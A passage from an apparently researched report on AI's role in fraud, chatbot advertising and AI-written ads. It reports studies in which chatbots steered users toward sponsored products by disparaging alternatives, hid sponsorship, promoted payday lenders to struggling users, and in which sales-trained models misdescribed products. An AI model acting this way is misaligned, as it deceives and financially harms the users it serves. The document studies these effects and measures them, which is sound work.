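Estimates that correct for unreported fraud don't solve this. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) describes a Consumer Federation of America estimate that true losses in 2025 were more than seven times those reported to the FBI. The estimate for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is also about seven times the FBI's figure, so it seems to be that figure multiplied by the same factor. That would assume that victims of AI scams report them as often as other fraud victims do.

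In Britain, the share of authorised fraud losses with no known origin rose from 4% in 2022 to 24% in 2025, according to UK Finance. UK Finance also records a loss when the fraud is confirmed, which for investment and romance scams can be years after the first message, so some of the record losses of 2025 must come from scams that started before today's models existed.

Rules and habits changed over the same period. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many victims of authorised fraud, which may have encouraged more people to report it. More payments also create more opportunities for fraud. Open Banking (2026) covers payments that British customers make directly from their bank accounts through apps and websites. It cites reports from banks that fraud is growing roughly in line with the number of these payments.

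Even so, people often attribute fraud to AI. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* cites UK Finance's view that AI has created a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals, and presents the two thirds of cases that began online as a reflection of scammers' use of AI. But by UK Finance's own figures, the online share was higher in 2022, at 78%, so the two-thirds figure isn't evidence that AI has made fraud easier to commit, though it may well have.

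### What security firms see

Security companies examine the messages themselves, so their evidence bears more directly on whether AI has made fraud worse. Proofpoint, which sells email protection, has publicly supported two quite different answers.

AI is removing signs that once helped people and filters recognise fraud. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes an attacker who wrote to more than 30 estate agents at one company. Each message came from a different account, asked about a different property and used different words. Every conversation ended with a request to join a video meeting, and in one of them the link led through a genuine Google address to an unrelated site. A filter that looks for repeated text or a suspicious sender would have had few signs to detect.

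The other comes from Selena Larson, a threat researcher at Proofpoint. At a conference in Dublin in November 2026, she called the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better "marketing nonsense". Coker (2026) reports her example of TA4903, a group known for convincing impersonations of American government bodies, in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*. Since the group began using AI, its emails often haven't matched their subject lines or attachments, and some have arrived blank. Its fake websites, now made with AI coding tools, look alike and are easier to spot. Larson added that flawless spelling can seem suspicious, because real people make mistakes.

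Both accounts come from a vendor, and the first supports Proofpoint's case for a newer kind of filter that judges what an email's sender is asking for. Larson's account is less obviously good for sales, but the company hasn't held to it consistently. Two days after the talk, TechRadar's *European cyber threats are growing much faster than other regions* covered a Proofpoint survey under a headline with the warning that AI lets criminals operate on an unprecedented scale.

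AI-written attacks are also hard to identify. A blank email or a mismatched attachment reveals that AI was used, but a competent message looks as if a person wrote it. Researchers who study the attacks they can recognise as AI-made will therefore see too many bad ones. The opposite error is possible in the estate agent case, where a person may have written messages that look AI-made. Their variety suggests AI, but a patient person could have written 30 property enquiries in an afternoon.

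Both accounts may be right, because sloppier attacks can still be more profitable if they reach enough extra people. What a gang takes is

total loss = people contacted × share who pay × average payment

Larson accepts that AI has made campaigns faster and easier to scale, so the disagreement is mainly about the second factor.

#### Espionage

Hackers working for governments use the same methods to steal information. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* describes a group that the security firm Volexity believes works in China's interests. The group registered web addresses that imitated companies such as Microsoft and Apple, and sent up to 26 phishing emails within three days. Volexity found no single piece of evidence that proved the group had used a language model, but judged that the evidence as a whole strongly supported that conclusion.

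An AI company can observe such work more directly when it happens on its own service. OpenAI has described users who drafted persuasive emails in several languages to people in universities and industry, with subject lines and style suited to local habits.

Careful impersonation alone is not a sign of AI, though, because spies could do it long before language models. In July 2026 another China-aligned group, TA419, posed as prominent economists and AI figures to steal login details, according to Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026). Successful spying also rarely appears in fraud statistics, since the victims lose secrets instead of money.

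### What data would show an effect

Researchers would first need to measure the three factors in the formula separately, because loss figures give only their product. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection software, states in its foreword to UK Finance's report that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62% in 2025. Confirmed cases of authorised fraud across UK Finance's members rose by only 7%. Criminals may have made many more attempts and succeeded in a smaller share of them, or the software may have got better at noticing attempts. Counts from the same banks, using the same definitions each year, could help to separate these explanations.

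A causal estimate also needs a comparison group, and countries with different languages could provide one. Before good language models existed, foreign scammers could write passable English more easily than passable Finnish, so AI should have increased fraud more in Finland than in Britain. Suppose, in an invented example, that losses to foreign text-based scams rose after 2022 by 60% in Finland and 35% in Britain. The difference of 25 percentage points would estimate AI's extra effect in Finland, provided that nothing else had made the two trends differ. It would not include any increase that AI caused in both countries.

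Account bans could provide further evidence. When an AI company closes the accounts of one scam compound, researchers could compare the change in that compound's income with the change at compounds that kept their access. Public records of cryptocurrency payments make this more feasible. But the banned compound might switch to another model within a day, and the comparison would then show no effect even if AI had made a large difference.

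The most direct evidence would come from inside the scam compounds, where managers already keep quotas and track which victims pay. If investigators seized those records along with the chat logs, they could compare workers who got ChatGPT early with those who got it later, and see whether the same scripts brought in more money per person contacted.

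## Can a chatbot steer what people buy?

Chatbots can steer people towards particular products, at least when people aren't spending their own money. In an experiment with free e-books, 61% of people chose a sponsored title when a chatbot promoted some of the books, compared with 22% of those who used a search page that listed sponsored titles first. The promotions in the experiment differ from the advertisements now in ChatGPT, which OpenAI says it keeps out of the chatbot's answers.

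### When the adviser is also the seller

Because an advertisement beside search results is separate from them, a shopper can scroll past it, block it with software or trust it less than the results, although many people fail to recognise it as an advertisement. An advertisement inside a chatbot's answer isn't set apart in this way. When the runner with the bad knee asks about shoes, the same chatbot responds to the problem, chooses which shoes to mention, describes them and answers any doubts. If a brand has paid for the chatbot to favour its shoes, the runner can't tell which sentences to discount.

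People dislike advertisements in chatbot answers but don't always notice them. In a survey of 48 people for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), only two (4.2%) rated such advertisements as acceptable. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested a chatbot that worked personalised advertisements into its answers. Its 179 participants often failed to recognise the advertisements and sometimes preferred the answers with undisclosed advertising, according to the summary in *LLMAdBench* (2026).

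### An experiment with 2,012 readers

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured what shoppers chose. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to each pick a book to keep from 5,495 Kindle titles. Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and showed its suggestions in a swipeable row.

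A computer randomly made one in five of the displayed books "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The experiment had five versions, with about 400 people in each:

| How the shop treated sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
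| Chatbot had instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to promote them without letting it show | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Most participants scored zero. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly promotional chatbot noticed any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it favoured.

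All five models had similar effects. The important difference was whether the chatbot argued for the sponsored books or only displayed them.

#### Why placement did so little

Showing sponsored books first had little effect, partly because the experiment tested a weak kind of placement. The chatbot retrieved five suitable books at a time and moved the sponsored one to the front, so a shopper who looked at all five saw the same books either way. The search page likewise moved two of its ten results to the top. Real advertisers can pay to show a product to shoppers who would otherwise never have seen it. The comparison between 61% and 22% therefore probably overstates how much more effective a persuasive chatbot is than ordinary search advertising.

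Placement can matter far more when an AI agent does the shopping. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested agents in a simulated shop that put the products it preferred in labelled sponsored slots near the top of the search results. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best purchase 100% of the time without these slots and 63.3% of the time with them. When the researchers moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot, the agent bought it in 48 of 60 attempts, up from none.

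#### How the chatbots promoted books

The chatbots mostly treated the books unequally and rarely lied about them. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, praised it more warmly and more often connected it to the reader's tastes. They described the other books flatly or added warnings. In an invented example, someone who asks for a mystery gets a paragraph on why the sponsored novel suits them perfectly, and one line saying that another novel starts slowly. Fact-checking would catch little of this, as with the misleading but true statements that chatbots used to promote conspiracy theories.

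Of the chatbots' tactics, warning about the alternatives was most strongly associated with people choosing the sponsored book, followed by describing the alternatives flatly. Connecting the sponsored book to the reader's tastes was also associated with that choice, but less strongly. The chatbots praised almost every sponsored book in superlatives, so the data can't show whether the superlatives worked. These comparisons also don't establish that the warnings changed anyone's mind, because the models chose their own tactics and may have used more of them with people who were already interested.

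The chatbot lost about half of its influence when it hid its intent, measured from the 20% that chance would give. Its influence seems to have come mainly from the obvious signs of bias. When the chatbot had to be discreet, the difference in length between its descriptions fell from 67 words to 29, and it almost stopped describing the unsponsored books flatly. After Salvi and colleagues adjusted for such differences in the text, the gap between the open and the discreet chatbot shrank from 20.5 percentage points to 1.7. The secret arguments about basic income involved a similar trade-off between hiding the intent and persuading.

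Even so, the discreet chatbot got nearly twice as many people to choose sponsored books as the search page did, and only 14.6% of its users noticed any bias.

#### What the "Sponsored" label did

The share of people who chose sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels and the warning, but this difference could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so the labels may have helped somewhat. The labelled version also ran a few weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable than one within a single experiment.

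A label shows which product someone has paid to promote, but it doesn't reveal that the chatbot is talking down the others. Labels also didn't change how the chatbot talked, except that it sometimes tried to present sponsorship as a sign of quality. The detection score of 35.1% in this version is hard to interpret because the researchers asked about bias or steering, and someone who had seen every label might reasonably answer that the shop had been open about its advertising.

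#### What people did when they learned the truth

After choosing, participants could keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. Repeating the choice after this disclosure comes close to the rough test for honest persuasion in the first section.

The share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three versions with a persuasive chatbot and by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot. With the search page it fell by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. About 35% had initially kept their book, so a drop of 5 points means that roughly one in seven of them changed their mind. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so they apparently learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

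Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created real conviction, because people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely to keep their book as anyone else. But about two thirds of all participants preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. The result suggests that persuaded people valued their books no less than other people did, but that most participants placed little value on them.

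#### What a free book can show

The experiment measured which of several free products people took. That matters to sellers, since much advertising aims to win customers from a rival rather than create new ones. The experiment can't show whether a chatbot would get people to pay more, or to buy something they would otherwise have done without. If anything, the results are discouraging for a seller who wants to increase total sales. Salvi and colleagues had predicted that more people would keep their book after talking to a chatbot, but found no clear increase.

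The participants also lost nothing by choosing badly, and the researchers had asked them not to look the books up online. Someone buying a mattress would have good reason to check the chatbot's advice. On the other hand, a real advertiser would promote books to the people most likely to enjoy them, which might work better than promoting them at random.

After the experiment, practical problems led the researchers to pay participants the retail price of their e-books in cash instead of giving them the books. This doesn't affect the results, because everyone had expected to receive a book.

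### Do models take the sponsor's side?

The chatbots in the book experiment were told to promote products. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when a company only encourages them to favour its sponsors, and doing so would make the customer pay more. They told 23 models to act as a travel site's booking assistant and to prioritise certain airlines, but left the final choice to the model. When a simulated customer asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a comparable one at about half the price.

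Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Wu and colleagues also tested what happened when a customer asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, and when a customer in financial trouble asked for advice and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. Five of the newer models gave these results:

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Brought up a sponsored flight without disclosing the sponsorship | Promoted a payday lender |
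|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | At least 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | At least 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% | 0% to 1% |

The middle column covers only the replies that mentioned a sponsored flight to a customer who had asked for another airline. No model did well on every measure. Claude recommended the expensive flight least often and almost never promoted the lenders, but it hardly ever told customers that an airline was a sponsor. The researchers found no false statements about prices, times or stops in any model's replies.

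For the flights, one could fairly argue that the models were only doing what their operator had asked, as a human sales assistant would, since a company may reasonably ask its assistant to mention its partners first. That argument is weaker for the loans, because the instructions told the models to promote the lenders only when necessary for the user's benefit.

#### Who gets the expensive recommendation?

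Models recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64% on average) than to those who seemed poor (49%). To find out what drove these choices, Wu and colleagues varied the customer's wealth *w* and the commission *r*, the share of the ticket price that the site would earn. They then described the probability *P* of a sponsored recommendation with this equation:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *α* + *β*(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + *γrc*ₛ

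Here *c*ₛ is the price of the sponsored flight and *c*ₙ is the price of the cheaper one. The number *α* measures a model's general tendency to favour the sponsor, *β* the weight it gives to what the customer would lose relative to their wealth, and *γ* the weight it gives to the site's commission. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the commission.

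Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated this test on the old model GPT-3.5 Turbo and published the rates behind the pattern:

| Commission | Customer has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

Raising the commission from 1% to 20% made almost no difference. The biggest jump came between customers with $500, who couldn't afford the sponsored flight, and customers with $5,000, who could. A salesperson who cared only about closing the sale would behave in much the same way, so this jump may not reflect concern for poorer customers.

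When customers had only enough money for the cheaper flight, models still recommended the expensive, sponsored one about 21% of the time on average.

#### Can instructions fix it?

Telling a model to put customers first doesn't always work. Most models that Wu and colleagues tested became less likely to recommend a sponsored flight when told to act only in the customer's interest. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often did the opposite and recommended it more than 90% of the time.

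Maier and colleagues tested what customers could do for themselves. They repeated the experiments with ten open models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. In some conversations they added a short request to the customer's message:

| Customer's added request | Sponsored flight, open models | Sponsored flight, OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
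| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's title attributes the effect to the table, but the prompt that asked for a table also told the model to choose by price. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked nearly as well on the open models, and nobody tested a table on its own, so the table may contribute little.

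The request to disregard the sponsors is more useful evidence because it worked without specifying what the model should choose. It could therefore help with products like novels, where the cheapest isn't necessarily the best. But customers would have to suspect that the chatbot has sponsors, and most people in the book experiment suspected nothing. The chatbots in that experiment also had firmer instructions to promote products, which a customer's request might not override as easily.

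None of these requests would help the person in financial trouble, who isn't comparing prices and may not know that better options exist. In the repeated experiment, the open models mentioned a payday lender or loan in 95.8% of conversations, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. A program counted mentions by keyword, so a warning against such loans would also count. Maier and colleagues estimate from a sample of 30 replies that this inflated the figures by less than 2%, but 30 replies are too few to rule out a larger error.

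#### How reliable are the percentages?

Researchers usually have another model read the replies and classify what each one recommended. Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three such judges. One counted a sponsored recommendation in 47% of them, another in 65% and the third in 71%. Their figures for how many replies concealed the sponsorship varied even more, from 5% to 34%, so the concealment rates in the earlier table are rough. The effect of the customer's requests is much more certain, because it was large with all three judges.

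### Chatbot advertising today

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would bring advertising to ChatGPT, and on February 9 it began showing ads to some American users, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By late August the business was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the business had reached 89 countries and had drawn more than 100,000 advertisers.

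The rules in OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* separate advertising from ChatGPT's answers. Advertisements appear below an answer with a clear label, or beside an image while ChatGPT is creating it. A separate system selects them based on the topic of the conversation and, unless the user objects, past chats. Advertisers can't change what ChatGPT writes, and by default ChatGPT can't see the advertisements. OpenAI doesn't accept political advertising or place advertisements near conversations about health or politics. It also doesn't show them to users it believes are under 18 or to those who pay for the Plus or Pro plans.

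If OpenAI follows these rules, its advertisements are closer to the sponsored results on the search page than to the persuasive chatbot, so the 61% from the book experiment doesn't apply to them. They could still be more effective than those sponsored results, because OpenAI matches them to the conversation instead of choosing them at random.

#### Advertisements that hold a conversation

In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, an advertising format introduced in its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Users can start a conversation with one of these agents after clicking an advertisement. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* that these conversations carry an advertising label and stay separate from ChatGPT's own answers. Before the launch, MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* described a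 set-up in which advertisers could give the agent their own instructions.

The book experiment is more relevant here, especially the version with labels, in which 55.5% of people chose a sponsored title. But its chatbot presented itself as a guide to the whole shop, whereas someone who clicks on a shoe company's advertisement knows they are talking to that company. The chatbot's most successful tactic was to cast doubt on the alternatives, which is probably less convincing from an agent that obviously works for one brand.

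Companies can already talk to customers through AI on Meta's platforms. *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, from the IPA, the British advertising industry's professional body, describes Meta's Business Agent, which companies can use to give customers a personalised service. The advertising technology firm Smartly sells advertisements on Meta's platforms that open a chat with a shopping agent. EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future* reports that Smartly told Business Insider these advertisements bring in five times as many sales as Meta's basic ones. Smartly has an interest in reporting a high number, and clients who pay for the chat format may also have better products or larger budgets, which could explain some of the difference.

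Google has shown ads in its AI Overviews on desktop computers since May 2025. Maier and colleagues report that Google had extended the ads to eleven more countries by that December.

#### Do the companies keep their promises?

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed the ads. This is weak evidence that the answers are independent of the advertising, because people don't lose trust over steering they haven't noticed. In the book experiment, people who talked to the persuasive chatbots were more satisfied than those who used the search page.

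Outsiders have little evidence about whether chatbots steer what people buy. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users can't check whether training has made a model favour some products, because they have no access to the training data or methods. *TourMart* (2026), a study of travel assistants, points out that a company's usual tests don't settle the question either. They count bookings, and a booking looks the same whether the assistant found the traveller a better hotel or steered them to one that paid a higher commission. The study found no public measurement of such steering for any assistant in use.

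An auditor could still test ChatGPT from outside by comparing how often it recommends a brand before and after the brand starts to advertise. Suppose that share rises from 20% to 22%. By the sample-size formula given earlier, the auditor would need about

16 × (0.2 × 0.8) / 0.02² = 6,400

answers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. They would also need to track similar brands that didn't advertise, because a new version of the model could change its recommendations for other reasons.

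Advertisers may also influence a chatbot's answers without breaking its maker's rules or paying its maker. The IPA says the magazine *TIME* creates versions of its articles for AI systems, and these can include information that brands have paid for. If a chatbot uses that information in a recommendation, the "Sponsored" label on the original may disappear. The AI search company Perplexity has reportedly blocked *TIME*'s sponsored material.

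## Do advertisements written by AI sell more, and mislead more?

In field experiments, AI has helped produce advertisements that get more clicks, but there is little evidence that they sell more. In simulations, models trained to win customers also misdescribed products slightly more often. These advertisements appear in feeds, search results and web pages, where readers can't question them as they can question a chatbot about a sponsored suggestion.

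### Training a model on clicks

Since November 2023, Meta has offered advertisers a tool that rewrites their text. An advertiser types a sentence or two, a language model suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run. The first model imitated selected advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, which Meta trained on clicks.

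The researchers began with old advertisements that had run with several human-written texts but the same picture, title and audience. For each pair of texts, they recorded which one had the higher click rate. They used these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores how likely a text is to attract clicks. Then the language model wrote new texts, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring kinds of text more likely. For an original text *x* and a new version *y*, the training maximised the average of

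*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × drift − *α* × length(*y*)

Here *r* is the reward model's score, and "drift" measures how far the language model has moved from its earlier behaviour. The length penalty counteracts the model's tendency to write overlong advertisements. No term measures whether the text is true, so an exaggeration that attracts clicks can score as high as an honest selling point. The advertiser still has to approve each version, which gives some protection if the advertiser is honest.

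Meta tested AdLlama on 34,849 American advertisers for ten weeks in early 2024, randomly assigning each to AdLlama or the imitation model. AdLlama raised the click rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13%. Both groups had an AI tool, so the test doesn't show whether AI writes better advertisements than people do.

Better writing may explain only part of the gain. Advertisers with AdLlama created 19.9 versions on average, compared with 16.8 in the other group. Meta's system favours the versions that perform best, so it had more to choose from for advertisers with AdLlama.

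### AI against human writers

A later experiment at Meta did include human writers. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, compared 10 messages written by people with 40 that a model had developed from human ones. A ranking model trained on earlier experiments guided the revisions. The test gradually showed the more successful messages to more people. The best AI message got 45.1% more engagement, such as opens or clicks, than the best human one. In two further experiments, the best AI message led by 46.7% and 36.2%.

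The AI had four times as many attempts in the main experiment, which makes its win less impressive. If both sets of messages had been equally good and equally varied, the best of the 50 would have come from the AI 80% of the time, and the top six would all have come from the AI, as they did here, about 24% of the time. But having more attempts is an advantage for an advertiser, because a model can write 40 versions for almost nothing.

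Testing mattered because the ranking model was bad at picking winners. Its favourite message finished 43rd of 50.

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, found no such advantage for more typical advertisements. They paired people with either another person or GPT-4o to create advertisements for a think tank. Working with the AI led people to submit 50% more advertisements each. Raters liked the text of the advertisements made with AI better than that of the human pairs, but liked the images slightly less. The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on X in early 2025 and found no difference between the two groups in click rate or cost per click.

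The two results are consistent if AI's main advantage is that it can supply many versions to test. Lee and colleagues compared the winners of a large test, while Ju and Aral took one or two advertisements from each participant. The models and tasks also differed, so this explanation is tentative.

#### Fitting the text to a personality

Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages matched to people's psychological profiles. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), these messages were generally more persuasive than unmatched or generic ones, even when readers knew that AI had written them. The benefit varied with the product or subject and was larger for some traits, such as extraversion. The survey also covers several studies in which a strong generic message did nearly as well as a personalised one, much as in the experiments on political arguments.

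*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports that AI matched human writers on personalised advertisements and outperformed them with general persuasion techniques, such as stressing that a product is scarce. In the test of general techniques, participants chose between two advertisements shown side by side. This measures which advertisement people prefer when paying attention to both, and they may behave differently when scrolling through a feed.

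### More clicks can mean fewer sales

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that purchases are the real goal. They used clicks because purchases are rare and therefore much harder to measure. Suppose 2% of the people who click go on to buy. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a rise in the click rate from 3.1% to 3.3% takes about 120,000 views of each version. Detecting the same relative rise in purchases takes about 6 million.

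The number of sales is

sales = views × click rate × share of clickers who buy

In an invented example, an honest advertisement gets 3,100 clicks from 100,000 views, and 2% of the people who click buy, which makes 62 sales. An exaggerated version gets 3,300 clicks, but more visitors are disappointed by what they find, so only 1.8% buy, which makes about 59 sales. A model trained on clicks would learn to write advertisements like the exaggerated one, even though it sells less.

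Sales figures don't show harm. A fake medicine can get many clicks and sell well, and the seller's data will look just like a good product's. Refunds, complaints and reported losses are better signs of harm, though incomplete.

### Does competition teach models to deceive?

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models to write sales pitches that win customers, then checked whether the pitches had become less truthful. The models worked from Amazon descriptions of electronic goods and were instructed to stay truthful. GPT-4o mini simulated 20 customers with different life stories. Each customer read two pitches at a time, explained their thoughts and chose one.

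In one training method, the models learned from the winning pitches. In the other, they also learned to predict the customers' reasons. El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its original version on 1,024 new products, while GPT-4o checked the pitches for misrepresentation:

| Model and training | Trained model's share of wins | Misleading pitches, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
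| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% to 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and reasons | 55.9% | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% to 1.43% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and reasons | 50.5% | 0.91% to 1.27% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that gave Llama its 6.3-point sales gain increased misleading pitches by 5.7% in relative terms. The method behind the 14.0% rise increased sales by 5.9 points, and that rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per 1,000.

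Even that rise is uncertain, because it came entirely from one of three runs. El and Zou ran the check three times and averaged the results. In the other two runs, Llama's rate of misleading pitches was 2.54% both before and after training.

The evidence that misrepresentation increases is stronger than the evidence for how much it increases. It rose for both models and both training methods in El and Zou's first experiment, and again when they repeated the experiment with customers described by age, income and similar facts. The largest rise in the repeat was from 2.44% to 3.58%, with a gain in sales of about 7 points.

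It is less clear that deception won customers. In the first experiment, Qwen's misleading pitches increased by about half, but its sales hardly rose. Perhaps training encouraged more specific and enthusiastic descriptions, and some of the added details happened to be false. The chatbots that made more false claims when pushed to persuade show a similar pattern.

The customers were simulated, a weakness El and Zou partly addressed by showing real people pairs of descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained on customers' reasons. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), people said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy. This is close to the simulated result, but nobody bought anything. Real customers can also look up a product, return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that such feedback might make a model less likely to make things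 up. It would work better for a product buyers can check quickly, such as a watch case, than for an investment that takes months to collapse.

### Scam advertisements on Meta's platforms

The best-documented harm from online advertising comes from scams. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing internal documents, that Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams, illegal casinos, banned medical products and other banned goods. Meta called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but declined to provide one. The article was the first of several about the documents, collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

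Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion advertisements a day in a narrower category, those with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them. It banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Below that threshold it charged likely scammers higher prices, which Meta says was meant to make them less competitive.

Meta's targeting could make the harm worse even when a person wrote the advertisement. According to the documents, people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because the system chooses advertisements based on their interests. A system that learns from clicks can therefore pick out the people most likely to fall for a scam, even if nobody intends it to.

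Two US senators called for federal investigations after the first article, and several lawsuits followed. On October 22, 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam advertisements. In *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office alleges that Meta helped create and refine the advertisements, and knowingly used account data to help advertisers target vulnerable people. Horwitz and Paul (2026) report in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* that Meta called the lawsuit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in the past year. That number can't be compared directly with the 15 billion a day, because one advertisement can be shown to many people.

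#### How much of this involves AI?

Meta's revenue figures don't separate advertisements made with AI from the rest. The clearest example of AI's possible role is a test by the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz, who placed scam advertisements offering a return of 10% a week. Meta's AI suggested ten alternatives, one of which began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised a "proven system". Horwitz used none of them, but his original advertisements still reached more than 20,000 users and brought in more than three dozen inquiries.

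Other evidence is less complete. Reuters reports that Japanese users saw fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an advertisement that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions. The number of versions suggests automation, but simple software can swap pictures and phrases without AI. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) cites an incident report that scammers used deepfake advertisements to defraud 5,000 Swedish investors of 500 million kronor, an average of 100,000 kronor each. This is weak evidence about AI-written text, because deepfakes are faked images, video or voices.

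The problem also began before advertisers had good language models. Internal documents from 2022 described a surge in fraud and a lack of investment in detecting it. Enforcement seems to have mattered a great deal since then. In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut banned advertisements from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, which it says was always temporary, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Changes in AI's abilities can't easily explain both a fall and a rise within a year.

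Whether AI helped write an advertisement could still matter in court. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) covers a dispute over Section 230, an American law that generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. If Meta's own tools wrote part of a fraudulent advertisement, it is harder for Meta to argue that the content came entirely from someone else.

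### Advertisements chosen from chatbot conversations

Conversations with chatbots give advertisers a new way to find customers. OpenAI uses these conversations to select advertisements in ChatGPT. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the advertisements they see on its platforms.

A conversation can reveal more than a click. Someone who asks a chatbot how to pay the rent until payday has explained why they need money, while a click on a loan advertisement may only show curiosity. Advertisements for a debt adviser and a payday lender would both be relevant to that conversation. A system trained only on clicks would show whichever advertisement people clicked more, even if it was for a loan that left the person worse off.

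There is little public evidence on how much chat data adds to what advertising platforms already know. The experiments that found a small benefit from personalising political arguments are a poor guide, because they changed how a chatbot argued for a position, while ad targeting changes which offer a person sees. A platform could measure the effect by leaving a random group of users' chats out of its ad targeting and comparing that group's purchases, refunds and complaints with everyone else's.

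### Is it manipulative, or does it just work?

The rough test from the first section is whether a message would still work if the reader knew who sent it, why, and what it left out. Meta's demonstration of its writing tool uses an advertisement for a bookshop that invites people to spend the weekend with a new book. Suppose a model trained on clicks rewrites it and more people visit the shop. A reader who learned that the shop had paid for the advertisement, and that the model chose the wording because similar wording had worked before, would still have the same reason to go. The new version is therefore more effective but not manipulative, though it would be manipulative if the model had invented a sale that ended on Sunday.

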